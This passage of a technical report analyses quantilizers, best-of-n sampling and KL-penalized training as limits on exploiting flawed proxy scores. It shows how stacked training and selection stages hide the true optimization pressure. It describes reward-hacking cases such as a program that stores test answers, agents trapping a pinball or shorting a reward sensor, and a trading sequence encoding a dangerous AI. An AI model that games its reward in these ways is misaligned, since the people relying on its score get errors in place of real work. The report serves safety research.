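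This argument assumes that the score has not shaped people's behaviour. Suppose a school hires at random from the top tenth of teachers, ranked by their pupils' test scores. If test scores have never affected teachers' pay, few of the candidates will have spent their lessons drilling pupils on likely test questions. If scores have determined bonuses for years, many may have. In both cases, this 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times as likely to hire a teacher who drilled pupils as a random choice from all the candidates would be, but the share of such teachers among the candidates is different.

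A sampler trained by reinforcement learning on the proxy score is like the teachers with bonuses. Training reduces the errors that the score penalizes and increases the ones it rewards, so the sampler's frequent mistakes may be exactly the ones that the score doesn't penalize.

### The bound for one error in a thousand

In the one-in-1,000 example, all the errors fall in the top tenth of the distribution and make up 0.001/0.1 = 1% of that tenth. The 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost therefore equals the bound of 0.01, so no smaller general bound is possible.

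A different ranking could make errors much rarer. If errors were spread evenly through the ranking, the quantilizer would still err once in 1,000 outputs, and if they all ranked in the bottom 90%, it would never err. The bound holds wherever the errors rank, which is helpful when developers don't know how errors they haven't thought of would score.

### Best-of-n has a similar cap

Best-of-n can return an output a only if at least one of the n candidates is a. The chance of this is at most n·p(a), where p is the base distribution, so the density ratio is at most n and the expected cost is at most n times that of the base distribution. This argument also works when outputs have equal scores.

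The formulas that Mroueh derived for best-of-n lead to the same limit. Rényi divergences are a family of measures with an adjustable order α. Higher orders give more weight to large density ratios. Mroueh's bound for best-of-n is

(1/(α − 1)) · log(n^α / (α(n − 1) + 1)).

As α approaches 1, this bound becomes the KL bound, log n − (n − 1)/n. As α goes to infinity, the bound becomes log n, and the divergence becomes the log of the largest density ratio.

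The table compares a quantilizer and best-of-n with the same cap, using the one-in-1,000 example. The KL and quantile figures assume that no single output has a noticeable share of the probability and that scores don't tie. Under these assumptions, a quantilizer's divergence is log(1/q). If an action straddles the cutoff, the divergence is lower. In the sorting example with q = 0.1, it is 1.75 nats instead of 2.30.

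| Cap (1/q or n) | Error rate, quantilizer | Error rate, best-of-n | Average quantile, quantilizer | Average quantile, best-of-n | KL, quantilizer | KL, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.0% | 0.95 | 0.909 | 2.30 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 10% | 9.5% | 0.995 | 0.990 | 4.61 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 0.9995 | 0.999 | 6.91 | 5.91 |

For the same cap, the quantilizer reaches a higher average quantile than best-of-n. It can also match best-of-n's average quantile with q = 2/(n + 1), which lowers the cap from n to (n + 1)/2. For n = 10, the cap falls to 5.5, but the KL divergence rises from 1.40 to 1.70 nats. Ranking the two methods by KL would therefore favour best-of-n, even though it gives weaker protection against rare harms.

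The same sampling procedure can implement best-of-N or approximate a quantilizer. Suppose a program draws N candidates from the base distribution and returns one of the top m at random. Each candidate has at most a 1/m chance of being returned, so no output becomes more than N/m times as likely as under the base distribution. With m = 1, this is best-of-N. With N = 1,000 and m = 100, it is close to a 0.1-quantilizer, and the cap of 10 holds exactly even though the program only draws samples and never computes the full distribution.

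Strong selection by this method requires many samples. A 0.001-quantilizer needs at least 1,000 candidates for each decision to provide about ten bits of selection, where each bit halves the possibilities. Jermyn (2022) argued in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that sampling this much is probably uncompetitive with using a bigger model and training it for longer. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

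### Testing quantilizers on human demonstrations

Developers could avoid the computation that sampling requires by training a model to imitate the selected actions, but the cap no longer holds exactly because the model may imitate them imperfectly. Carey tested quantilizers of this kind in three simulated tasks. He ranked human demonstrations by a flawed proxy score, kept the top fraction and trained neural networks to imitate those. He compared these networks with ones that imitated all the demonstrations and with reinforcement learning agents that maximized the proxy.

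In *Mountain Car*, the true goal was to reach the finish quickly, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. The reinforcement learning agent stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing. In *Hopper*, the goal was for a one-legged robot to stay up and move forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. The agent leaned until it fell over. In *Video Pinball*, the proxy was the game's score, while true performance included a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. The agent trapped the ball there indefinitely.

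The quantilizers had better true performance than the proxy-maximizing agents in all three tasks, but only the 0.01-quantilizer in *Hopper* did substantially better than imitating everyone. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Theory offered a guarantee only in *Video Pinball*, because it was the only task in which the omitted part of the reward could never be positive.

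Carey listed two sources of error that the theorem does not cover: the algorithms had only samples from the base distribution, and the networks only approximated the quantilizer. The datasets were also small, with 380 to 3,835 demonstrations per task. The experiment supports the claim that starting from human behaviour reduces exploitation of a proxy, but gives little evidence that selecting the top fraction improves on imitation.

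### Repeated decisions

The factor of 1/q applies to one decision. If an agent quantilizes two decisions separately, a particular pair of actions can become 1/q² times as likely, and over 100 decisions the factor can reach 1/q^100.

Taylor illustrated this with a game in which an agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much reward. The base distribution is uniform, and the agent plays twice with q = 0.125. If it quantilizes each round separately, both numbers are above 0.875, which has a probability of 1 in 64 under the base distribution. A harm that occurs only when both numbers are that high would become 64 times as likely. If the agent instead quantilizes the pair by its total, it picks at random among pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and the same harm becomes only eight times as likely.

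Treating the whole sequence as one decision therefore restores the guarantee, but it earns much less reward than quantilizing each round separately. Over 100 rounds, the base earns 50 on average. A 0.1-quantilizer over complete sequences earns about 55, while quantilizing each round separately with q = 0.1 earns 95. To keep its overall cap at 10, the separate version would need a q of about 0.977 in each round and would earn only about 51.

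The separate version is acceptable if costs add up across decisions. In the one-in-1,000 example, a person making 1,000 decisions would cause one error on average, and a 0.1-quantilizer would cause at most ten on average. The quantilizer's expected total grows with the number of decisions, but it stays at no more than ten times the person's.

However, some harms depend on the combination of choices. Taylor imagined a trading program that buys or sells one share each minute, with a base distribution that gives each choice equal probability. Another computer records the choices as ones and zeros and runs the result as a program after a million choices. A sequence that encodes a dangerous AI would be catastrophic, even though no single choice in it is more than twice as likely as under the base. Taylor did not think independent quantilization would actually produce such a sequence, but a limit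 on each decision cannot rule it out.

Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilization in 2018 to Markov decision processes, a standard model in which each action affects which state comes next. Her version replaces the base distribution with a reference policy, such as the way a person would act, and assumes that every state has an unknown non-negative penalty. The penalty may be large in some states, but its average over the states that the reference policy visits is at most 1. The agent then picks the policy π that maximizes

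average reward − η · (largest ratio of π's visits to the reference policy's visits, over all states),

where η sets how much the penalties matter, and visits to later states count for less. If the reference policy spends 0.1% of its time in a harmful state, a policy with a largest ratio of 10 spends at most 1% of its time there.

There is generally no simple "top fraction" in this setting, because an agent can't visit states in whatever proportions it likes. When future rewards shrink by a constant factor at each step, the best policy can still depend only on the current state, though it may need to act at random. Kosoy also gave an algorithm that finds such a policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Her penalties add up over time, so this guarantee wouldn't cover the trading example either unless each state included the record of past trades.

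### Ordinary actions with very high stakes

Everyday actions may have enormous indirect effects, some good and some bad. These could nearly cancel in the average over human behaviour, even if the bad effects alone were very large. A quantilizer might then multiply the harms and lose the benefits that had balanced them.

For instance, suppose that 90% of ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other 10% have a hidden loss of 9.01. The hidden effects average −0.001, so the demonstrations look nearly perfect by Carey's measure. If the proxy ranks the harmful actions highest, a 0.1-quantilizer always picks one of them, and the average hidden effect becomes −9.01. The cost bound still holds, because the losses alone average 0.901 under the base distribution, and dividing by q = 0.1 gives a bound of 9.01. The term c(1 − q)/q in Carey's formula accounts for this case, and it equals 9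 when c = 1 and q = 0.1.

This outcome occurs only if the harmful actions tend to score higher on the proxy. If the indirect effects were unrelated to the score, they would still cancel out after selection. Many accidental effects may be unrelated to it, but an agent that is good at predicting consequences could find actions whose harmful effects raise its score. MIRI mentions a possible remedy, which Taylor called targeted impact, that requires low impact only within a specified domain. It could help if designers can say in advance where serious hidden losses might occur.

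### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with short plans?

The title of one entry on LessWrong's *Quantilization* page equates a quantilizer with an optimizer that has a "bounded amount of output". The argument uses a base distribution of random strategies, written as strings of bits. A particular n-bit strategy appears with a probability of about 2^(−n), so a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q must do at least as well as the best n-bit strategy. Conversely, about one random strategy in 2^n is in the top fraction 2^(−n), and an optimizer can describe such a strategy by its position in a long pseudorandom list, which takes about n bits plus a constant. The two systems therefore perform about equally well, and if limiting an AI's output is not enough to make it safe, quantilizing may not be either.

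The argument is persuasive for random strategies, but the choice of base distribution changes what the extra bits can do. Almost all random commands to a coffee-making robot would just make it twitch, so a quantilizer over them would need a tiny q to make any coffee, and its cost bound would be useless. Suppose instead that people operate the robot by remote control and succeed half the time. A 0.25-quantilizer over their attempts could succeed every time with only two bits of selection. An optimizer limited to two bits would choose among a few human attempts, which is much safer than choosing any short computer program.

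A related worry is that an agent aiming only for good results might hand the task to a maximizer. MIRI's reply is that a quantilizer can avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under its base distribution. This reply weakens as people get used to delegating decisions to optimizing software, because delegation is then an ordinary human action.

### Assuming few corrupt states instead

A quantilizer can also work without human demonstrations if errors in the score are rare among all the available options. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents whose observed reward may differ from the true one. They call a state corrupt if the two differ. Their example is a household robot that discovers it can short-circuit its reward sensor by standing in the shower, which makes the sensor give the maximum reading.

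They first proved that some assumption about the corruption is necessary. An agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows the true rewards. If any pattern of corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The robot in the shower can't tell whether its sensor is wrong there or was wrong everywhere else.

Everitt and colleagues therefore assumed that only a small fraction r of the states is corrupt and that good states are common. Specifically, for any δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the states has a true reward below δ. Their agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Since at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states qualifies, the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most r/(1 − δ). The average true reward is then at least

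δ · (1 − r/(1 − δ)),

which is highest when δ = 1 − √r. If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97 and the regret is at most about 0.06. Agents that maximized reward could have regret close to 1 under the same conditions. The researchers acknowledged that agents outside simple problems usually can't stay in any state they choose, and they also developed a more general version.

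Their agent in effect uses a uniform base distribution over states, so the guarantee depends on how designers divide the world into states. If they describe the shower in enough detail to split it into thousands of states, the fraction of corrupt states rises.

Randomizing over actions instead of states can also undo the protection. Everitt and colleagues considered a choice in which one action leads to an honest state with a reward just below 1, while all the others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Soft-max, which picks actions at random but favours high-scoring ones, almost always ends up in the corrupt state when there are many actions. The quantilizing agent randomizes equally over the two states, so it gets the honest reward half the time.

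## A sampler already selected by the same score

Developers often train a language model on a score and then use the same score to choose among the trained model's outputs. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) observe in *InfAlign* that people rarely use a model trained on human preferences as it is, and usually add best-of-n or a similar procedure. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) describes each such procedure as a map from one distribution to another. The best-of-n KL bound limits divergence from the input distribution, which here is the trained model, so it leaves out whatever optimization the training applied.

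If training has exactly the same effect as best-of-m sampling, a short calculation recovers the missing part. Below, p₀ is the original reference, p₁ is the trained base and P is the distribution of the final selected outputs. The rule for combining two rounds of best-of-n and the formula for the ideal result of reinforcement learning come from published work. The formulas for excess KL, the quantilizer version and the worked numbers are original to this report.

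### Best-of-n from a best-of-m sampler

If we draw 10,000 candidates from the original reference and divide them into ten groups of 1,000, the highest scorer in each group is a best-of-1,000 sample. The highest scorer among the ten group winners is the highest scorer of all 10,000 candidates. Best-of-10 from a best-of-1,000 sampler is therefore the same as best-of-10,000 from the original reference.

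The general proof uses distribution functions. Let F₀(s) be the probability that one draw from the original reference scores at most s. The best of m draws scores at most s only if all m do, so the trained base has the distribution function

F₁(s) = F₀(s)^m.

Best-of-n from the trained base raises this to the power n:

F_P(s) = F₁(s)^n = F₀(s)^(mn).

The result also holds for samplers that can produce the same output more than once. Beirami and colleagues showed that best-of-n returns a particular output with probability F^n − G^n, where F is the chance that a draw scores no higher than that output and G is the chance that it scores lower. Replacing F and G with their m-th powers gives F^(mn) − G^(mn), which is the probability under best-of-mn.

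Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) state the rule in *BOND* for two rounds of equal size: best-of-N from a best-of-N distribution is best-of-N² from the original. Their method trains a model to imitate the best-of-N distribution, so that a single sample gives a similar result. In one experiment they trained summarization models this way with N equal to 4, 8 and 16. Beirami and colleagues mention an earlier language model, Llama 2, whose developers fine-tuned it on best-of-n outputs. These models only approximate a best-of-m sampler, but they show that such a base is realistic.

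The table applies the rule to the earlier example, in which the original reference makes an error once in 1,000 outputs and the proxy score ranks all errors at the top. Each row shows the result of running best-of-10 on a base that is itself a best-of-m sample of the original reference. The KL figures assume, as before, that no single output has a noticeable share of the probability.

| m | KL from the trained base (nats) | KL from the original reference (nats) | Error rate of the trained base | Error rate after best-of-10 |
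|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no training) | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 3.62 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 1.40 | 5.91 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1.40 | 8.21 | 63% | 99.995% |

The reported divergence is 1.40 nats in every row, although the error rate ranges from 1% to almost 100%. The KL formula depends only on quantiles, which are relative to the sampler that produced the outputs, so the best-of-10 figure contains no information about the base.

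Comparing the two systems by proxy score wouldn't reveal the problem either. Best-of-10 from the trained base in the last row amounts to the best of 10,000 original draws, while best-of-10 from the original reference is the best of another ten. The trained system therefore scores higher with probability 10,000/10,010, or 99.9%, even though it returns an error almost every time.

The same number of nats can also raise or lower average quality, depending on the base. On Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, with the made-up coefficients used earlier, best-of-10 from the original reference raises the gold score from 0 to 0.67. A best-of-1,000 base is already past the curve's peak, and best-of-10 from that base lowers the gold score from 0.76 to 0.65.

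### Why the KL divergences of the two stages do not add up

With m = 1,000 and n = 10, training contributes 5.91 nats and the later selection contributes 1.40. Their sum is 7.31, which is 0.90 less than the true distance of 8.21 nats. Subtracting the formula for each stage from the formula for best-of-mn gives the difference in general:

Suppose a sampler returns the highest-scoring of m independent draws from an untrained base distribution. Taking the best of n independent outputs from this sampler, using the same score, is equivalent to taking the best of mn draws from the base. If ties have probability zero, the KL divergence from the base is log(mn) − 1 + 1/(mn), while the divergence from the sampler is only log n − 1 + 1/n. Adding the sampler's own divergence from the base, log m − 1 + 1/m, still doesn't give the full divergence, because [log(mn) − 1 + 1/(mn)] − [log m − 1 + 1/m] − [log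 n − 1 + 1/n] = (1 − 1/m)(1 − 1/n), which is positive when m and n are both greater than 1.

The logarithms cancel and the remainder is always less than one nat, so adding the KL divergences from each stage is a fair approximation for two rounds of best-of-n. The approximation can be much worse for other kinds of training.

To see why, split the log ratio of P to p₀ into two parts, log(P/p₁) and log(p₁/p₀), and average both over outputs drawn from P. This gives an identity that holds for any three distributions for which the terms are finite:

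KL(P‖p₀) = KL(P‖p₁) + E_P[log(p₁/p₀)].

The last term resembles the KL divergence of the trained base from the original reference, but that divergence averages the same log ratio over outputs of p₁, not P. The divergences from the two stages sum to the total only if these averages are equal. When both stages use the same score, the later selection favours outputs that training had already made more likely, so the average over P is higher.

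The four sorting programs from the first example show this. Suppose training amounts to best-of-2 on the 20 tests, and a user then runs best-of-2 with the same tests. Training moves the model 0.141 nats from the original, and the later selection moves its outputs 0.168 nats from the trained model. Those outputs are 0.566 nats from the original, almost twice the sum of the two steps. The probability of the program with stored answers rises from 5% to 9.75% after training and to 18.5% after the final selection.

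### Two quantilizers in a row

Quantilizers combine in a similar way. Suppose a recruitment agency shortlists the top 1% of teachers by their pupils' test scores, and a school then hires at random from the top tenth of the shortlist, using the same scores. The school is hiring from the top 0.1% of all teachers. If it treats the shortlist as its base distribution, it will calculate that a teacher in the final pool is 10 times as likely to get the job as under a random choice from the shortlist, but that teacher is 1,000 times as likely to get it as under a random choice from all teachers.

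To prove this, we can place the original outputs on a line from 0 to 1 in order of score, giving each an interval as long as its probability. A quantilizer with fraction q₁ keeps the top interval of length q₁ and multiplies the density there by 1/q₁, without changing the order. A second quantilizer with fraction q₂ keeps the top q₂ of that interval, which has length q₁q₂ on the original line. Its output distribution is therefore exactly that of a q₁q₂-quantilizer on the original reference. This works even when an output straddles a cutoff, because each quantilizer keeps only the part of that output's interval above the cutoff.

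In the one-in-1,000 example, a 0.01-quantilizer raises the error rate from 0.1% to 10%. A 0.1-quantilizer that uses the first quantilizer as its base then raises it to 100%. The cost bound holds at both steps, since 0.1%/0.01 is 10% and 10%/0.1 is 100%. But someone who multiplied the original error rate by the second quantilizer's stated factor of 10 would expect errors at most 1% of the time.

The KL divergences of two quantilizers do add if no output straddles a cutoff. For example, log 100 + log 10 = log 1,000, or 6.91 nats. Every output the first quantilizer keeps has the same density ratio, 1/q₁, so selecting among these outputs can't change the average log ratio. The excess is zero, but the error rate still reaches 100%.

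Beirami and colleagues analysed "rewind-and-repeat", which draws candidates until one reaches a fixed score, rather than keeping a fixed fraction of them. If each draw succeeds with probability w, the method needs 1/w draws on average, and the KL divergence of its output distribution from the base is log(1/w) nats. The sampler described earlier wrote the stored-answers program once in 10,000 attempts before it was trained on the 20 tests, and once in 20 attempts afterwards. If no other program it can write passes all of those tests, sampling until one does returns stored answers from either version of the model. The divergence is 9.2 nats from the original version and 3.0 nats from the trained one.

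Training makes the sampler find the exploit sooner. Within 100 attempts, the original sampler would find it about 1% of the time and the trained one more than 99% of the time.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Best-of-m is a convenient model of training, but reinforcement learning usually maximizes the average score r minus β times the KL divergence from a reference. The ideal solution, which both Beirami and colleagues and Sessa and colleagues use, is

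p₁(y) = p₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. A smaller β means stronger optimization. A sampling procedure in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) shows what this distribution looks like. Draw K candidates from the original reference and return one of them with probability proportional to exp(r/β), instead of always returning the best. As K grows, the output approaches the ideal solution.

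For this base, log(p₁/p₀) equals r/β − log Z. Putting that into the identity gives

KL(P‖p₀) = KL(P‖p₁) + KL(p₁‖p₀) + (E_P[r] − E_{p₁}[r])/β.

The excess is the further gain in average score divided by β. Unless all outputs score the same, selection on r raises the average score, so the total exceeds the sum of the stages. The excess has no general upper limit. The more strongly training optimized the score, the more KL from the original reference each additional point adds.

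Suppose that scores under the original reference are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and β = 1/3. Training shifts the mean to 3 and leaves the standard deviation at 1, which gives a KL divergence of 4.5 nats from the original reference. Best-of-10 sampling from this trained base raises the mean by another 1.54, with a KL divergence of 1.40 nats from the trained base. The two divergences sum to 5.9 nats, but the selected outputs are about 10.5 nats from the original reference, because the shift in the mean adds another 1.54 × 3 = 4.62. If outputs scoring in the top 0.1% under the original reference are errors, then 46% of the trained base's outputs are errors, as are 99.8% of the outputs that best-of-10 selects from it.

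Two rounds of penalized training on the same score show the same effect. If the second round uses the first round's policy as its reference, the exponents add, and the final policy is proportional to p₀·exp(r/β₁ + r/β₂). With normal scores and β = 1/2 in both rounds, each round's policy is 2 nats from its own reference, but the final policy is 8 nats from the original. Some training methods update the reference this way many times.

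Sessa and colleagues showed that best-of-m is a special case of the same formula. For a continuous sampler, it is the ideal solution when the reward is the log of an output's quantile and β is 1/(m − 1). This explains why its excess stays below one nat, since a log quantile can't rise above zero and a strongly selected base is already close to that limit. Going from best-of-1,000 to best-of-10,000 raises the average log quantile from −0.001 to −0.0001. Multiplying this gain of 0.0009 by 1/β, which is 999, gives the same excess of 0.90 nats.

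The identity holds even though an actual training run only approximates the ideal solution. Anyone with both checkpoints can compute the log ratio of the trained model's probability to the original reference's for each selected output, average these values, and add the result to the best-of-n bound. Apart from sampling error, the sum is an upper bound on the KL divergence from the original reference.

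### Density ratios at most multiply

Largest density ratios are easier to combine than KL divergences. For every output,

P(y)/p₀(y) = [P(y)/p₁(y)] · [p₁(y)/p₀(y)].

If training makes each output at most m times as likely as under the original reference, and later selection makes it at most n times as likely as after training, then the combined increase is at most a factor of mn. The largest combined increase can be smaller than this, because the two stages may give their largest increases to different outputs. When both stages favour the same high-scoring outputs, it is usually close to mn.

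This rule can reveal a risk that KL may not. Raising an error's probability from one in 10,000 replies to one in 100 can take as little as 0.036 nats, so a developer might regard the training as negligible. If the score ranks that error at the top, best-of-100 returns it 1% of the time from the original model and 63% of the time from the trained one. Adding the KL figures for the two stages gives at most 3.65 nats, hardly more than the 3.62 for best-of-100 alone. Multiplying the density ratios caps the combined ratio at 100 × 100 = 10,000. Applied to the original error rate of one in 10,000, that cap gives a bound of 100%, so the original error rate no longer provides any protection.

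*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes best-of-N as effectively KL-regularized unless N grows exponentially. This is correct for KL divergence from the sampler, because each additional nat requires almost three times as many candidates. But previous training on the same score can multiply the effective N by a large factor before the user draws any samples. Choosing the best of ten samples from a best-of-1,000 base has the same effect as choosing the best of 10,000 from the original.

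### When earlier training does no harm

Both guarantees remain true for a trained base, but the cost bound can become useless. In the last row of the first table, the base errs 63% of the time, so the bound for best-of-10 is 10 × 0.63 = 6.3 errors per output. A developer who measured the trained base's error rate would see this immediately. The mistake is to apply the factor of 10 to an error rate measured before training.

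Training on the proxy also doesn't necessarily raise the error rate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, reports that best-of-n performance depends on the number of samples, the reward model's accuracy and the reference policy. The next table keeps the original error rate at one in 1,000 and changes only where the errors rank. The trained base is again a best-of-1,000 sample from the original reference.

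| Position of the errors in the original ranking | Best-of-10 from the original | Trained base | Best-of-10 from the trained base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 1.0% | 63% | 99.995% |
| Spread evenly | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Between quantiles 0.989 and 0.990 | 0.9% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| Bottom 0.1% | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

In the third row, the errors score well but not as well as the best correct outputs. Mild selection makes these errors more common, but strong selection filters them out. In this case, a trained base is safer than the original reference, even though its training used the same proxy. The KL figures are identical in all four rows, so they can't show which case applies.

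Earlier training on a different, more accurate score can reduce errors even when the later proxy is as bad as possible. Suppose the untrained base errs once in 1,000 outputs, and training has the same effect as best-of-2 with a careful reviewer who ranks every error last. The trained base then errs only when both candidates are errors, which happens once in a million outputs. Best-of-10 with the flawed proxy raises that rate at most tenfold, to once in 100,000 outputs. Without the earlier training, the same bound would be 1%.

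Training on an unrelated objective can move a model far from the original reference without weakening the guarantee. Suppose the training has the same effect as best-of-1,000 selection for a friendly tone, and tone is unrelated to both the proxy score and the errors. The trained base still errs once in 1,000 outputs, and best-of-10 by the proxy still errs 1% of the time. The KL divergences add exactly in this case, for a total of 7.31 nats from the original reference, so a large distance from the original is not by itself evidence of exploitation.

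If one stage selects for low scores and the other for high scores, the total KL divergence from the base distribution can be smaller than the divergence either stage produces alone. Taking either the lower-scoring or the higher-scoring of two candidates moves a continuous sampler 0.193 nats. Doing one after the other leaves it 0.136 nats from the base distribution.

It can be hard to tell whether an objective is really unrelated. Training a model to write fast programs uses no correctness tests, but it could still make the stored-answers program more common, because looking up a stored answer is often faster than sorting a list. That program would then rank at the top on the unit tests.

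Changing the prompt can have a similar effect without any training. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers asking a language model to write as a good and extremely capable person, and warns that this also makes bad outcomes more likely. For example, the model might imitate a biologist whose beneficial invention makes engineered pandemics more likely. A quantilizer run on the prompted model uses the prompted distribution as its base, so 1/q doesn't include the effect of the prompt. One commenter on the post expects the safety lost through filtering to matter less than a training distribution that was already unsafe. The commenter also considers the performance penalty important, but suggests that training a student model on the filtered outputs might avoid it if the safety problem were solved. Quantilizing that student by the same score would multiply the factors, as in the hiring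 example.

### Experiments that combined training and selection

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) tested best-of-n and reinforcement learning, separately and together, on OpenAI's browsing system, starting from a 175-billion-parameter model trained on human demonstrations. People preferred this model's best-of-64 answers to its ordinary answers 68% of the time. They preferred answers from a version trained by reinforcement learning, without best-of-n, to the same ordinary answers 58% of the time. Both methods optimized the same reward model, and using them together brought little benefit over best-of-n alone.

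A base already optimized against the score would produce this pattern. Nakano and colleagues suggested that the shared reward model was easy to overoptimize, especially by reinforcement learning, and noted that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves best-of-n less to choose from. The reward model was also trained mainly on answers from demonstration-trained and best-of-n policies, so it may have been less reliable on answers from the reinforcement learning model. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, but it does show that training on an imperfect proxy can improve a model, since people preferred the reinforcement learning model when neither model used best-of-n.

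Mild selection after training can also be worthwhile if developers plan for it. Balashankar and colleagues found that the best training reward for a model differs depending on whether people will use its ordinary answers or sample it with best-of-4. They changed the training reward to put more weight on the highest quantiles. Compared with the best existing training methods, this raised the best-of-4 win rate over the base policy by up to 3% for helpfulness and up to 8% for summaries. A larger, separate model judged the answers, and its judgments matched human preferences about 77% of the time.

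Their graphs plot these best-of-4 win rates against the KL divergence of the trained model from its demonstration-trained starting point. That divergence includes the training but leaves out the later selection. Someone who reports only the best-of-n formula leaves out the training instead. For long and varied replies, best-of-4 adds about 0.64 nats, plus an excess that depends on how strongly the training had already favoured the same outputs.

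## Training that keeps moving its reference model

Some training methods measure KL divergence from a reference model that they keep replacing with newer checkpoints. Each replacement, or reference reset, returns the measured divergence to zero. After many resets, a model can be far from its original reference even though every logged divergence was small.

### Distilling best-of-n repeatedly

BOND (short for best-of-n distillation), the training method that Sessa and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind in 2024, requires a choice of n, which is hard to make in advance. A large n can over-optimize the score, makes training more sensitive to errors in the estimated quantiles, and requires many samples. Their iterative version therefore uses a small n and repeats a short cycle:

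1. Copy the original reference and call the copy the anchor.
2. Train the model to imitate the best of n samples from the anchor.
3. Make the trained model the new anchor and return to step 2.

By the composition rule for best-of-n, M perfect rounds are equivalent to best-of-n^M from the original reference. The table shows ten rounds with n = 2 for the example where one output in 1,000 is an error that gets the highest score.

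| Rounds | Equivalent selection from the original | KL from the current anchor (nats) | Sum of KL over all rounds | KL from the original reference | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best-of-2 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.2% |
| 3 | Best-of-8 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 1.20 | 0.8% |
| 5 | Best-of-32 | 0.19 | 0.97 | 2.50 | 3.2% |
| 10 | Best-of-1,024 | 0.19 | 1.93 | 5.93 | 64% |

Each later round of best-of-2 adds almost log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the distance from the original model, but the KL from the current anchor is only 0.19 nats. Adding up the separate divergences underestimates the total by less than one nat after two rounds of best-of-n, but by four nats after ten rounds of best-of-2.

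Smaller steps make the sum even less informative. The formula also works for fractional n, if training multiplies the density at quantile u by n·u^(n−1). With n = 1.1, each round moves the model only 0.0044 nats from its anchor. After 73 rounds these values sum to 0.32 nats, but the model is 5.96 nats from the original.

Sessa and colleagues tested iterative BOND on summarization with n = 2 and n = 4, replacing the anchor every 1,000 training steps. Rewards in ordinary BOND runs with fixed N levelled off, soonest for the smallest N, while rewards in the iterative runs kept improving. Both kinds of run had essentially the same trade-off between the average log quantile of the outputs and KL from the first reference, so moving the anchor did not reduce the total KL needed for a given improvement. The researchers measured success with the reward model used in training, so their results can't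 show whether people would have preferred the later summaries.

A practical version, J-BOND, fixes n at 2 and moves the anchor slightly at every step by averaging its weights with the model's. Google used J-BOND to train several released models, including Gemma 1.1.

*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when best-of-n is repeated indefinitely. If nothing keeps the model close to the original reference, it ends up producing only top-scoring outputs. In the example with four sorting programs, ten rounds of best-of-2 are enough to return the stored-answers program almost every time. The paper also analyses a version that mixes the original reference back in after each round, and proves that with suitable mixing weights it converges to the equilibrium of a game with a KL penalty toward the original.

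How far the model drifts depends on how much of the original distribution is mixed back in each round. Suppose that each round multiplies the current model's best-of-2 distribution, raised to the power 1 − w, by the original distribution, raised to the power w, and rescales the result. If the current model is equivalent to best-of-m from a continuous original, the next one is equivalent to best-of-(2m(1 − w) + w). With w = 0.6, the process settles at best-of-3, which has a KL divergence of 0.43 nats from the original. With w = 0.5, m grows by 0.5 every round without limit. The original therefore needs more than half of the weight to hold the model at a fixed distance.

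### Adding up rounds of reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues considered repeated rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers periodically collect new comparisons and train a new reward model. They made two simplifying assumptions: that the coefficients α and β of their gold-score curve stay the same in every round, and that the distance d = √KL adds across rounds. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, each one contributes

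(d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)),

and the total gold score is

d(α − β log d + β log k).

Dividing the same distance into k rounds therefore gains βd log k. Gao and colleagues noted that this holds only up to some number of rounds, because they expected the curve to fail at very short distances. The calculation also assumes a new reward model in each round. Resetting the reference but keeping the old reward model changes the measured KL without correcting any of that model's errors.

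Under the second assumption, a round of 4 nats covers a distance of 2. Four such rounds cover a distance of 8, or 64 nats, whereas adding the KL values gives only 16 nats. The assumption holds exactly if scores are normally distributed and every round shifts their mean in the same direction without changing their spread. The KL divergence is then half the square of the shift in standard deviations, so four equal shifts produce 16 times the divergence of one.

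Other kinds of training give different totals. Each of four rounds of best-of-147 also measures about 4 nats, but together they move a continuous sampler only 19 nats. If each round changed a separate, unrelated feature of the outputs, the total would be exactly 16. A log that records 4 nats for each of four rounds is compatible with all of these totals.

Gao and colleagues based the assumption on single training runs, in which √KL grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. They left both assumptions for later research. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) proves that, for one regularized algorithm, the policy after t − 1 updates is at most r_max(t − 1)/λ nats from the demonstration-trained model, where r_max is the largest possible reward and λ is the regularization strength. That limit grows linearly with the number of updates. If each round added the same amount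 of √KL, KL would grow quadratically, which could stay within the limit for a while but not indefinitely.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the closest experiment to the one Gao and colleagues had proposed three years earlier. Their experiment had four rounds and used a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In each round they collected synthetic comparisons for 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They varied how each round reused earlier data, reward models and policies.

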